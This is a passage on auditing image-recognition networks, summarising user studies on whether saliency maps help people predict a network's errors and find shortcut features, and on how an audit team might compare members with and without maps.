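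Earlier studies had conflicting results, and finding a face is much simpler than finding an unknown shortcut. But shuffling the images takes no extra effort, so auditors should do it anyway. The second experiment suggests that the same auditor can also examine a repaired model if she knows it has changed.

People can learn a lot about a network from its predictions alone, as Sixt and colleagues' study also showed. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 68 people to predict the output of a network that detects vehicles in street scenes. All of them saw its correct detections, misses and false alarms, and half also saw saliency maps. Both groups became better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, and the maps gave no additional benefit.

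An audit team can run the same comparison by giving some members only the predictions and others the predictions with maps. A small team can't measure a small benefit this way, because detecting a gain like the 5.6 percentage points in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study with 80% probability would take about 60 people per group. But the team can compare the two groups' lists of suspected features. If the members without maps listed the same features, the team can go straight to testing those features on edited images.
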